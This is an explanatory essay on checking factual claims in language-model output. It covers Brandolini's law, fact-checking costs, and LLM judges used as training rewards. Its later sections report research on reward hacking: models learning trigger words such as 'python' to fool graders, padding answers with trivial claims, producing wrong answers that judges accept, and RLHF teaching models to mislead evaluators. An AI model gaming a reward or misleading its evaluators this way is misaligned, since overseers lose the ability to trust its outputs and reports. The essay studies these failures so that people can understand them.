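# Checking factual claims that require outside evidence

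## Which claims cannot be checked from the text alone

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs containing factual claims about dates, places, quantities and who did what. A checker can check a few of these claims by reading carefully. The rest require outside evidence, meaning information that appears in neither the question nor the answer, such as a document, a database or a record. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *EAVer*, a paper on automatic fact-checking, that a fluent answer can contain plausible but unsupported statements that are hard to detect in the response as a whole.

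The problem affects developers as well as readers. Developers automatically score large numbers of answers to compare and train models, and the scoring program often has only the text to work with.

### Five claims about one person

Take an invented biography, and treat its subject as a real woman of whom few people have heard:

> Edda Thorsnes (1861–1924) died at 63. Her home town, Bergen, is a port on the west coast of Norway. In 1903 she patented a folding herring crate. The harbour office fined her four kroner in March 1899 for blocking a quay. As a girl she often dreamed of the open sea, though she never told anyone.

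Subtracting the two dates gives an age of 62 or 63, depending on her birthday, so a reader who knew nothing about Thorsnes could still reject an age of 71. A matching age proves much less than a mismatch, since a writer who made up both dates could easily make up an age to fit them. A reader can also catch an answer that misreports a document the user pasted into the question by comparing the two. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) calls output that conflicts with the prompt or the supplied context an intrinsic hallucination, and output that the model's training data cannot verify an extrinsic hallucination. A reader cannot detect an extrinsic hallucination from the conversation alone.

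Strictly speaking, the location of Bergen is also outside evidence, but most educated readers remember it, and a language model can supply it without a search. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that uses this stored knowledge. It groups an answer's claims by the person or thing they are about and assigns each claim a confidence level. If every claim in a group has high confidence, the checker gives its verdicts directly. If any claim is doubtful, it searches the web for the whole group. This method depends on the model assigning low confidence to the claims that need checking, and the researchers found that access to a search tool is not enough to make a model do that.

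To verify the patent, a checker needs a search tool and a patent database that goes back to 1903. It also needs a way to tell this Edda Thorsnes from other people with the same name.

Suppose the only record of the fine is in an unscanned ledger in the city archive. Someone has to visit the archive or write to the archivist to check it, because a web search would find nothing whether or not the fine was real.

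No record could refute the childhood dreams, because Thorsnes told no one about them. A checker needs a rule for handling such statements. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a method for scoring the factual claims in long answers, leaves them out. It extracts only claims about an event or state in the real world, with enough detail to identify it, and skips opinions, fiction and advice. Song, Kim and Iyyer criticize an earlier method for extracting "My grandpa assembled a TV", a private anecdote, and "All My Sons has key themes", which is too vague to test. The amount left to check varies widely with the kind of writing. They counted 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in a model's short stories and 2.08 in its biographies.

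### Sums and programs

Some answers can be checked without outside evidence. A calculator can confirm that 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 equals 79.637, and one can test a computer program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. As is typical in the field, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a paper on training methods, calls a task verifiable if an objective ground truth exists to measure an answer against, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with beauty or creativity. The biography fits neither category well, because whether the harbour office fined Thorsnes is a question of fact, but the checker has no ground truth at hand.

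Checking is also easier than doing for some tasks but not for others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks suit machine training, Wei says that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, whereas checking an essay full of factual statements may take longer than writing it. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark. Short factual questions can benefit from such preparation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists factual question answering, checked by database lookup, alongside mathematics and code as a field where a program can verify answers. One stored date is enough to check an answer about when Thorsnes died, but nobody can store in advance everything a model might assert about her in an open-ended biography.

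Checkers for sums and programs also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In programming, expanding one benchmark's tests 80-fold cut measured pass rates by up to 28.9%, because the original tests had let wrong programs through. A developer can fix faults like these at a desk, with a better comparison rule or more tests, but that work cannot supply outside evidence such as a ledger in Bergen.

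### Truth, support and plausibility

A claim is true if things were as it describes them. A source supports a claim if it contains information that confirms the claim. A claim is more plausible to a reader the better it fits what that reader already expects. Almost anyone would find a fine of four kroner for blocking a quay plausible, whether or not it happened.

Automatic fact-checkers mostly measure whether a source supports a claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) chose this approach explicitly in *FActScore*, which much of the later work builds on. They asked whether a given source, in their case Wikipedia, supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true in some global sense, because sources conflict and users differ in which ones they trust.

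Their examples, from a chatbot with web search, show that a claim can have some of the three properties and lack others. The chatbot wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week. Both versions are plausible, and a reader without the page has no reason to prefer either. In another case, the human checkers marked a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported. His Wikipedia page does not mention it, but the newspaper's page does. An answer that repeated a third Wikipedia passage had support but was wrong, because the passage credited a film with bringing its director "various" debut awards and a table in Wikipedia lists only one.

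Evidence can support a claim, contradict it, or fail to cover it, and the last outcome is common. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with Google search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only nine, or 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, nearly always because the results did not cover some part of the claim. Since contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive cases under one label, "unsupported". This simplification is reasonable, but it gives false statements the same label, and the same penalty, as true statements that the search missed.

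### Counting claims

To score a long answer, a grader first has to divide it. Sentences are too large a unit, because Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences from the 2023 version of ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore divided answers into atomic claims (which they call "atomic facts"), short statements of one fact that a grader can check separately. For instance, the sentence about Bergen contains the claim that the town is a port on the west coast of Norway, which is common knowledge, and the claim that Thorsnes came from there, which is not.

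Factual precision is the share of an answer's extracted claims that the evidence supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all extracted claims

Divided this way, the biography contains about eight claims: the year of birth, the year of death, the age, the home town, the town's location, the patent, the fine and the dreams. If a search supports six of them and finds nothing on the fine or the dreams, factual precision is 6/8, or 75%, even if the fine really happened. A grader that follows Song and colleagues in dropping the dreams would report 6/7, or about 86%.

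For long answers, Chen and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of extracted claims that are incorrect, which they equate with one minus factual precision. By that calculation, a quarter of the biography counts as hallucination, even if all of it is true. For short questions, the rate is the share of answers that are incorrect, so a model can lower it by replying that it does not know. Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, had a hallucination rate of 61.9% on long answers and 60.6% on short ones before the researchers trained it further.

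Neither number measures how much an answer tells the reader. A biography that stated only where Bergen lies would have a factual precision of 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledged this gap, which is why the detail level, the number of supported claims, matters too. They tested biographies because these consist largely of specific, objective statements and their subjects range from famous to obscure. ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. The model is long out of date, but the result shows why a person like Thorsnes is a harder test than a head of state.

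### Judges and rewards

A judge is a person or a language model that scores an answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) uses "LLM-as-a-Judge" to mean language models that evaluate. In the simplest setup, a developer sends the judge the question, the answer and an instruction to rate the quality from 0 to 10. Other developers supply a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria met, including negative weights for bad behaviour, and divides by the total of the positive weights, so the best possible score is 1.

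Developers combine such judges with stricter checks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, reports using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model judges for tasks with no checkable answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the published accounts of several other models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. If a judge has no search tool, reference answer or reference document, it can assess the claims about the patent and the fine only from memory and by how plausible they sound.

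The score becomes a reward when developers use it for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. In a widely used variant, group relative policy optimization, what counts is an answer's advantage over the others in its group:

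advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four answers receive a reward of 1 and two receive 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are then +1 and −1, and the model shifts towards the answers that received 1. The calculation uses only the rewards, so an answer that cites an invented patent and receives a 1 reinforces such sentences exactly as much as one that cites a real patent.

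### Why training makes a bad check worse

When a developer uses a judge only to compare finished models, its mistakes distort only the comparison. When the judge is used in training, the model changes in response to the mistakes, which can make them more frequent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using long decimal sums, where they knew every correct answer and could plant errors in the grader. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final performance much the same. The same happened when the grader rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid the format and then kept improving. The grader did far more damage when it accepted a kind of wrong answer that the model could learn to produce. When it accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose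 to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every answer earned the reward, and improvement stalled.

In another run, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something resembling Python code followed by an arbitrary number, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report that the model ended up with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a faultless grader. The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of this outcome, since a grader can be wrong very rarely until the model finds what triggers the error. When the trigger was "Certainly", performance only levelled off, because a model can open with that word and still do the arithmetic.

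Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving at what its designers wanted to measure. A model can do this without making a false statement. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes how this can happen when the reward penalises the hallucination rate. If an answer has four errors among twenty claims, its rate is 20%. Adding twenty true but trivial claims halves the rate without correcting any of the errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a related effect in an existing reward for factual accuracy, which rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

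A judge can still be useful without being nearly perfect. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges, and inexpensive judges often did almost as well as the best. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, came within 0.010 of the best judge's result on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Very weak judges could still do harm, and one mid-quality judge produced models that scored lower than they had before training. The researchers measured success by the verdicts of three stronger language models, and they caution that agreement with those verdicts does not establish correctness. An error shared by all the judges would not show up in the results.

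## Why refuting a claim costs more than making it

Developers could avoid many of these errors by having someone look up every claim in every answer, but looking up a claim usually takes much longer than writing it.

In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini turned this observation into an adage when he wrote on Twitter that the energy "needed to refute bullshit is an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a television talk show with the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. People now call the adage Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle.

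### Speech indifferent to truth

"Bullshit" also has a technical sense in philosophy. In *On Bullshit*, an essay of 1986 that became a bestselling book in 2005, Harry Frankfurt distinguished the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true, only whether it serves a purpose, such as appearing well informed. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) gives a definition in symbols, due to Caminada:

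C p ∧ ¬B p ∧ ¬B ¬p

The speaker communicates p, does not believe that p is true, and does not believe that p is false either.

A writer who does not care whether a claim is true has almost no work to do. Lying about Edda Thorsnes's patent requires knowing something about it, but this writer can put down whatever fits the sentence. Some of these claims will be true by luck, so a checker cannot dismiss them all as false and has to look up each one.

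*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that Frankfurt's definition of bullshit does not require a human speaker. On this view, any process rewarded for making convincing statements, whether or not they are accurate, produces bullshit. The description is a better fit for a language model rewarded for impressing a judge than for one rewarded for matching known answers.

Because rebutting a claim takes longer than making it, a speaker in a live debate can make more claims than an opponent has time to answer. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this tactic the Gish gallop in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish. Suppose a debater makes twelve weak points in three minutes, and each takes a minute to rebut. An opponent with three minutes can answer only three, and the audience may assume that the other nine are correct. The journalist Mehdi Hasan advises choosing the weakest point, refuting it thoroughly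 and telling the audience what the opponent is doing. That may win a debate, but someone scoring the whole speech still has to check the other eleven claims. Long answers from language models pose the same problem, though without any intent to overwhelm. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues tested contained about 35 claims in 155 words.

### Where the checker's time goes

The writer of the Thorsnes biography could invent the fine of four kroner in a few seconds. A checker must first find a source, and often has to answer several questions to check one claim. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, paid people to read professional fact-checks and reconstruct the questions behind them, and collected about three per claim. For instance, to check whether Franklin Roosevelt got the idea for Social Security from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, a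 checker has to find out what Social Security is, when Roosevelt introduced it and who devised it.

Publishers employ in-house checkers to check claims before a story appears. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) found that these checkers verify every line, rely heavily on Google, and sometimes use Nexis, a paid service that covers news articles and legal documents.

Next, the checker has to decide whether to trust what the search found. A website that mentions Thorsnes's patent might have copied the claim from the answer being checked. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022), a study of European fact-checkers, lists judging the credibility of sources among the tasks that software could not yet do reliably enough on its own.

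Showing that something did not happen is harder still. One line in the Bergen ledger would confirm the fine, but to refute the claim, the checker would have to read every entry for March 1899 and have reason to believe that the harbour office recorded all its fines. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) points out that this difficulty protects people who make unfounded claims, because they can act as if they had done their part and leave others to disprove the claims.

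Professional fact-checkers must also explain their verdicts. The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles requires members to document and source each check well enough for others to replicate it, according to the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). A colleague then reviews the work. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) quotes a staff member at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, as saying that the reviewer "virtually does the same amount of work as the writer". An editor there said each check needs at least three people. Someone who only has to score an answer can skip the published explanation, so scoring takes less work than a professional fact-check.

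### Vaccines and autism

The claim that vaccines cause autism is a common illustration of Brandolini's law. In a fraudulent 1998 paper, Andrew Wakefield claimed to have found a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal later retracted the paper, and Wakefield lost his medical licence. Exposing the fraud removed his evidence, but it could not show that no link existed. Researchers had to study large numbers of children to show that.

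A standard rule of thumb gives an idea of how many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many children in each group:

children per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average share of children diagnosed across the two groups, and d is the difference between them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of unvaccinated children receive a diagnosis. If vaccination doubled the share to 2%, about 2,400 children per group would be enough to detect the increase. If vaccination raised it only to 1.1%, the study would need about 166,000 per group. No study can rule out effects of every size, so a careful researcher reports an upper limit on any increase. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* mentions this as a problem for science communication, since the public needs to know how much a negative result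 rules out.

The claim "vaccines cause autism" takes three words to state, but refuting it took extensive research, which found no link. Persuading the public has been even harder. The claim still circulates and has contributed to vaccine hesitancy. However, a checker who sees it in a chatbot's answer today can look up the conclusion in a minute and mark the answer wrong, without repeating the research.

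### The cost of a whole answer

For an answer with n claims, the two sides of the comparison are:

cost of writing = n × w

cost of checking = n × (s + r + j)

Checking a claim involves searching for evidence, reading it and judging whether it supports the claim. Suppose a person writes an answer with 30 claims from memory, at an average of half a minute each. That takes 15 minutes. If each claim then needs an average of three minutes of searching, four of reading and two of judgment, checking takes 30 × 9 = 270 minutes, or four and a half hours. That is 18 times as long as the writing took. At these rates, the ratio is the same for any number of claims, but each claim adds eight and a half minutes to the difference.

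Fan and colleagues found that paid crowdworkers took an average of 8.8 minutes to check a claim. The study used 500 claims, and workers had a search bar that excluded fact-checking websites. For each claim, they gave a verdict and a justification of at least 20 words. Graduate students who volunteered for the same task took about twice as long and were more accurate. For professionals, Fan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Hassan and colleagues of 15 minutes to one day per claim. Adair and Yang wrote in *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers* (2014) that each claim takes hours of research, but they gave no timings. Adair knew the work first-hand because he founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. All these figures are from 2020 or earlier, before fact-checkers had today's AI tools.

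Checking the 30-claim answer would take a professional seven and a half hours at 15 minutes a claim, or 30 working days at one day a claim. Few organizations would have the staff or budget to do this for even a modest number of answers. Of the 141 that responded to the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 74.5% had a budget under $500,000 in 2025.

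Checks also arrive late. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) followed 63 narratives on X that fact-checkers eventually addressed. The median first check came four days after the narrative appeared, when 79% of the posts about it were already up. For 32% of the narratives, the first check took more than a week. These delays include the time it takes to notice a claim and decide to check it, so they overstate the time spent on the check itself.

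### Is the factor really ten?

Brandolini did not base his adage on measurements. Effectiviology, in *Brandolini's Law*, calls it a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and prefers the weaker statement that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. A study measuring the ratio would have to time both the writing and the checking of the same claims, but Fan and colleagues timed only the checking.

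Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who covers disinformation, fact-checked a popular YouTube video by a pineapple importer that was full of medical claims about COVID-19. Yates said the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to check, because he had to call experts, transcribe the interviews and write a readable article. Assuming eight-hour days, checking the video took 96 times as long as making it. But Yates could only guess how long the video took to make, and he was describing a case that had exasperated him. The example shows that the ratio can be far above ten, but it can't be used to estimate the average.

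The ratio can also be far below ten. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies written by language models, at a cost of about $4 per biography. At those wages, $4 buys 10 to 16 minutes, or less than half a minute for each of the 35 claims in a typical ChatGPT biography, compared with 8.8 minutes per claim in Fan and colleagues' test. The claims were simpler, and the researchers had removed most of the searching. They chose only people with a Wikipedia page and told the freelancers to check against Wikipedia alone. A language model had already split the text into claims for the freelancers to correct. Each freelancer also checked three biographies of the same person at a time, so the reading for one helped with the next two.

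The formula above overstates the cost in such cases, because it charges for a new search and a new document with every claim. If k sources cover all n claims, a better estimate is:

cost of checking = k × (s + r) + n × j

With one source and the same invented times as before, the 30-claim answer takes 7 + 60 = 67 minutes to check instead of 270. But a single source may not support a claim that other sources do. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three of them.

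Checking also takes little effort when someone else has already done it. *The Rise of Guardians* (2018) studied Twitter users who replied to dubious posts with a link to an existing fact-check. Half of these replies came within 34 minutes, although a minority of slow ones raised the mean to 2.26 days. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Using artificial intelligence to expand fact-checking* describes Squash, a tool meant to do the same for live speeches within seconds by transcribing politicians' words and matching them to published checks. Its results were inconsistent because people phrase the same claim in different ways. Verdicts can also go out of date. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the example of a claim about infection rates that is wrong today but correct next week.

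Sometimes a claim takes more work to make than to check. A historian might spend a week in the Bergen archive looking for the fine and then cite the ledger page, which a colleague could check in minutes. Brandolini's adage is about people who skip that week of work, so it describes careful research poorly.

### What language models change

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that fake news was already cheap to produce, because it needs none of the resources that reporting does, and that generative AI has lowered the cost further. If a model writes the 30-claim answer in half a minute and a person still needs 270 minutes to check it, the ratio of checking time to writing time rises from 18 to 540.

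Wikipedia's volunteer editors have already faced this problem. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the stricter rules, complained that an AI agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". This affects checkers too, because the $4 check relied on an encyclopedia that volunteers had already reviewed.

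Models can also save checkers time. Fan and colleagues used one to write a short brief on each claim, with relevant questions and answers from the web, which cut volunteers' checking time by about 20%. But briefs can also make people careless. When crowdworkers received briefs written by humans, about 45% of them gave a verdict without searching, and those verdicts were less accurate. Most professional fact-checkers now use AI in some form. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 77.4% of organizations use it for research, but only 5.8% expect it to take the lead in their work over the next three years.

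An automatic grader checks claims without a human. Min and colleagues built one and ran it on 6,500 more answers, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Such a grader can cut the time for searching, reading and judging to almost nothing if the evidence is online, but it cannot read the unscanned ledger in Bergen. If a person needs two days in the archive to check the claim about the fine, that one claim takes 16 hours, nearly four times as long as checking the other 29 by hand at nine minutes each.

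## Why a judge without sources rewards confident fabrication

A language model can score an answer in seconds if it judges the text alone, without searching for evidence. But a claim like the one about Edda Thorsnes's patent looks the same whether the writer found the date in a register or made it up.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks what year Thorsnes patented her herring crate, and the model lacks this information. Its response can be "I don't know", a vague answer, or a specific year. Assume that the vague answer is true and that a specific year is right 20% of the time.

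We also assume that a judge without sources prefers specific, confident answers to hedged ones, and gives the three answers illustrative scores of 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. We compare this judge with a hypothetical checker who has the same preferences but looks up the patent and gives 0 for a wrong year.

| Answer | Judge without sources | Checker with the patent register |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know the year. The patent register would show it." | 4 | 4 |
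| "She patented it early in the twentieth century." | 6 | 6 |
| "She patented it in 1903", if right (20%) | 8 | 8 |
| "She patented it in 1903", if wrong (80%) | 8 | 0 |
| Naming a year, on average | 8 | 1.6 |

The judge without sources cannot score the right year above the wrong one. It would give the sentence "She patented it in 1903" the same 8 whether the patent dated from 1903 or 1905, because it has only the wording to go on.

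Most real judges fall somewhere between these two, because they remember some facts. Let p be the chance that the writer's year is right and a the share of wrong years that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every right year, then:

average score for naming a year = 8 × (p + (1 − p) × a)

For the checker with the register, a is 0 and the average score is 8p. This gives the writer sensible incentives, because naming a year beats the vague answer only if the writer is more than 75% likely to be right, and beats admitting ignorance only above 50%. For a judge that accepts every wrong year, a is 1 and p drops out of the formula. An expert on Thorsnes and a writer who picks a year at random both average 8, so looking the year up doesn't raise the average score.

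Training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score higher. Suppose a model writes four answers to the question: the hedged one, the vague one, "1903" and "1911". The scores are 4, 6, 8 and 8, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.66. Group relative policy optimization gives the hedged answer an advantage of −1.51, the vague one −0.30, and each of the two years +0.90. The model becomes more likely to write either year, even though at most one can be right.

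A developer could instead tell the judge to reward caution. If the hedged answer earned 8 and the specific one 4, the model would stop inventing years, but it would also stop giving years that it knew. Changing the scores cannot solve this, because the judge gives the same words the same score whether or not the model knows the year, so the same answer scores highest in both cases.

The argument therefore depends on how often judges accept claims they should reject, and on whether they favour confident answers. The evidence on the first point is much better.

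### How many unsupported claims get through

Zheng and colleagues measured several judges' false support rate, the share of claims labelled unsupported that a judge wrongly marks as supported. Each judge received a question and a long answer, and had to extract and label the answer's claims. One test set, with 22,532 claims, came from the data behind VeriFastScore, a grader that searches for evidence. The other, FaStFact-Bench, had 6,954 claims labelled by human annotators. The researchers also tested five graders that use search: VeriFastScore, FActScore (Min and colleagues), VeriScore (Song and colleagues), SAFE, and FIRE.

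| Judge | Search | False support, VeriFastScore data | False support, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | Yes | 64% | 66% |
| FIRE | Yes | 64% | 48% |
| FActScore | Yes | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | Yes | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | Yes | 38% | 36% |

Without search, even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one set and 42% in the other. For a writer who is right 20% of the time, the formula gives naming a year an average score of 6.0 at the higher rate and 4.3 at the lower. Guessing therefore does as well as the true but vague answer at the higher rate, and worse at the lower rate, though it still beats admitting ignorance. The exact results depend on the illustrative scores, and a judge's false support rate on Thorsnes's patent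 could be quite different from its average.

On FaStFact-Bench, surprisingly, four of the five graders with search accepted more unsupported claims than Opus 4.8 did without it. However, the four graders that rely on prompts rather than a specially trained model ran on GPT-4.1, which is weaker than Opus 4.8, so it is fairer to compare them with GPT-4.1 without search. All four had lower rates than GPT-4.1 on the VeriFastScore data, and three did on FaStFact-Bench. The exception was SAFE, at 66% against GPT-4.1's 61%. Search generally helped, but a stronger model could make up for not having it by relying on memory. Zheng and colleagues did not run these graders on Opus 4.8, so their comparison cannot show how much search would help a better model.

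VeriFastScore had the lowest rates, but its developers trained it on data similar to one of the two test sets. Its margin over Opus 4.8 was 31 points on that set and only 6 on FaStFact-Bench.

Zheng and colleagues instructed their checker to label a claim "unsupported" if the evidence contradicts it or fails to confirm its date, number, name or causal link. Like Song and colleagues' label, this one covers true claims that the search missed, so a judge that accepts such a claim because it correctly remembers the fact is marked wrong. A judge presumably accepts true claims more readily than false ones, so it probably accepts false claims less often than the table suggests.

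The rates also cover only claims whose wording a program could match to a labelled claim. FActScore and FIRE split the answers in FaStFact-Bench into claims so differently from the annotators that relatively few matched, which makes their figures on that set less reliable. A judge can also lower its false support rate by rejecting more claims, supported or not, so Zheng and colleagues report an overall score that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. On FaStFact-Bench, Opus 4.8 scored 72 without search, and the best of the five graders with search scored 69.

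### Choosing between two answers

Developers often ask a judge which of two answers is better, instead of asking it to check each claim. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *OPENREWARD*. They had a language model write a question about a document, then answer it twice, once with the document and once from memory. The judge had to choose between the answers, and the researchers counted the one written with the document as correct. Random guessing would score 50%.

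GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 54% without tools. It scored 70% on questions drawn from Wikipedia, 48% on scientific ones and 44% on medical ones. Among other general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36% on the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51%. The medical test had 1,000 questions, so random guessing would rarely score more than three points from 50%. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore systematically favored the answers written from memory, choosing them about two times in three.

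With search tools, GPT-4o's average rose to 63%, and its medical score to 53%. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained less than two points on average.

These results are harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues assumed that the answer written with the document was better and did not have people check each pair. If the model already knew the subject, its answer from memory may have been just as accurate. Random labelling errors would pull every judge's score towards 50%, but could not push it down to 33%. A score that low requires a consistent preference for the answers written from memory, which could be legitimate. The prompt listed clarity, completeness and helpfulness as criteria alongside factual correctness, and an answer that sticks closely to one document may be less complete than one that draws on everything the model remembers.

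A judge may also have been able to tell the answers apart by style. Hu and colleagues took RM-R1, a judge without a search tool that had scored 54%, and trained it on about 27,000 of their pairs. Its score rose to 68%, although it still could not look anything up. It had presumably learned what an answer written with a document tends to look like. In a sample pair from the paper, one answer opens with a statement that the information provided does not discuss the topic and that the response will rely on the model's own knowledge. A judge could reject that answer without knowing anything about the subject. If many pairs are like this one, training on them would also teach a judge to penalize honest admissions that information is missing.

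These problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret. The comparison with and without tools is more reliable because GPT-4o judged the same pairs both times, with the same labels and stylistic clues. Its gain of nearly nine points with tools suggests that it had lacked evidence, but it still disagreed with the labels more than a third of the time.

A test with cleaner labels gives a similar result. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. A language model planted an error in each answer by negating a sentence or swapping a technical term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". People then checked that the altered answers were plausible but wrong, which left 1,001 examples. When GPT-4o judged answers one at a time, without search, it was right 67% of the time and missed about a third of the altered ones. When it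 saw the original and altered versions side by side, it was right only 60% of the time. The versions were almost identical apart from the planted error, so differences in style could have had little effect on its choice.

GPT-4o also located the swapped term in only 47% of the answers that had one. Among the smaller open models in the study, 61% of wrong attempts to locate an error pointed to unrelated text, often a prominent scientific term. Asking the models to reason step by step before judging did not generally help. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may catch more of these errors. But the questions concerned well-documented science, which a model is far more likely to recall than a fine in Bergen.

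### Credentials and confident prose

The other assumption was that judges prefer specific, assured answers. A direct test would rewrite one answer in hedged and confident versions with the same facts and compare the scores. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether a judge defers to credentials. The study gave six models pairs of answers to factual questions, with a sentence about who had written each one. In one condition, the first answer was attributed to "a human expert in the field" and the second to an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged.

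GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it carried the expert label. The difference was 7 points when the label said only that a human had written the answer, 30 points when labels dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 2 points when labels gave the author's gender. The judge responded most to labels that might suggest an answer was reliable.

Each model also had to explain its choice, and GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label in its explanations. A developer who read them would not have learned that the label had affected the choice.

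This experiment had only 100 pairs per condition, and the labels were separate from the answers. A model in training usually cannot attach an expert's name to its work, but it can write "according to the Norwegian patent register" without having seen the register. Judges may well give credit for such phrases too, but Marioriyad and colleagues did not test this. It is therefore plausible, but still an assumption, that judges prefer confident wording.

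Human raters face the same difficulty when they do not look anything up. Before developers relied heavily on model judges, they commonly trained chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites two studies from that period. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and models trained to predict their ratings can prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that RLHF can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it. Replacing the human rater with a language model makes rating cheaper but does not supply the missing evidence.

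### Training on the judge's approval

Zhou's own experiments tested what happens when a model is trained on the approval of a judge without sources. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose answer key makes it possible to measure exactly how often the judge is wrong. Neither the judge nor the training procedure had access to the key.

In the main experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training problem and then judged them itself. Where it accepted one answer and rejected another, training made answers like the accepted one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. Zhou ran two rounds of this and then tested the model on 1,319 new problems. After training, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct had gone from 0.21 to 0.20.

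The model had become better at producing wrong answers that the judge would accept. In one run, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before the last round of training and 91% after it. These answers were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. The problem came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training method, because when Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded the model for matching the answer key, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

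Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Models from other developers, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. Even a panel that passed an answer only if all three judges accepted it let through 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that deceives one is likely to deceive the others. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the panel also accepted many more of them.

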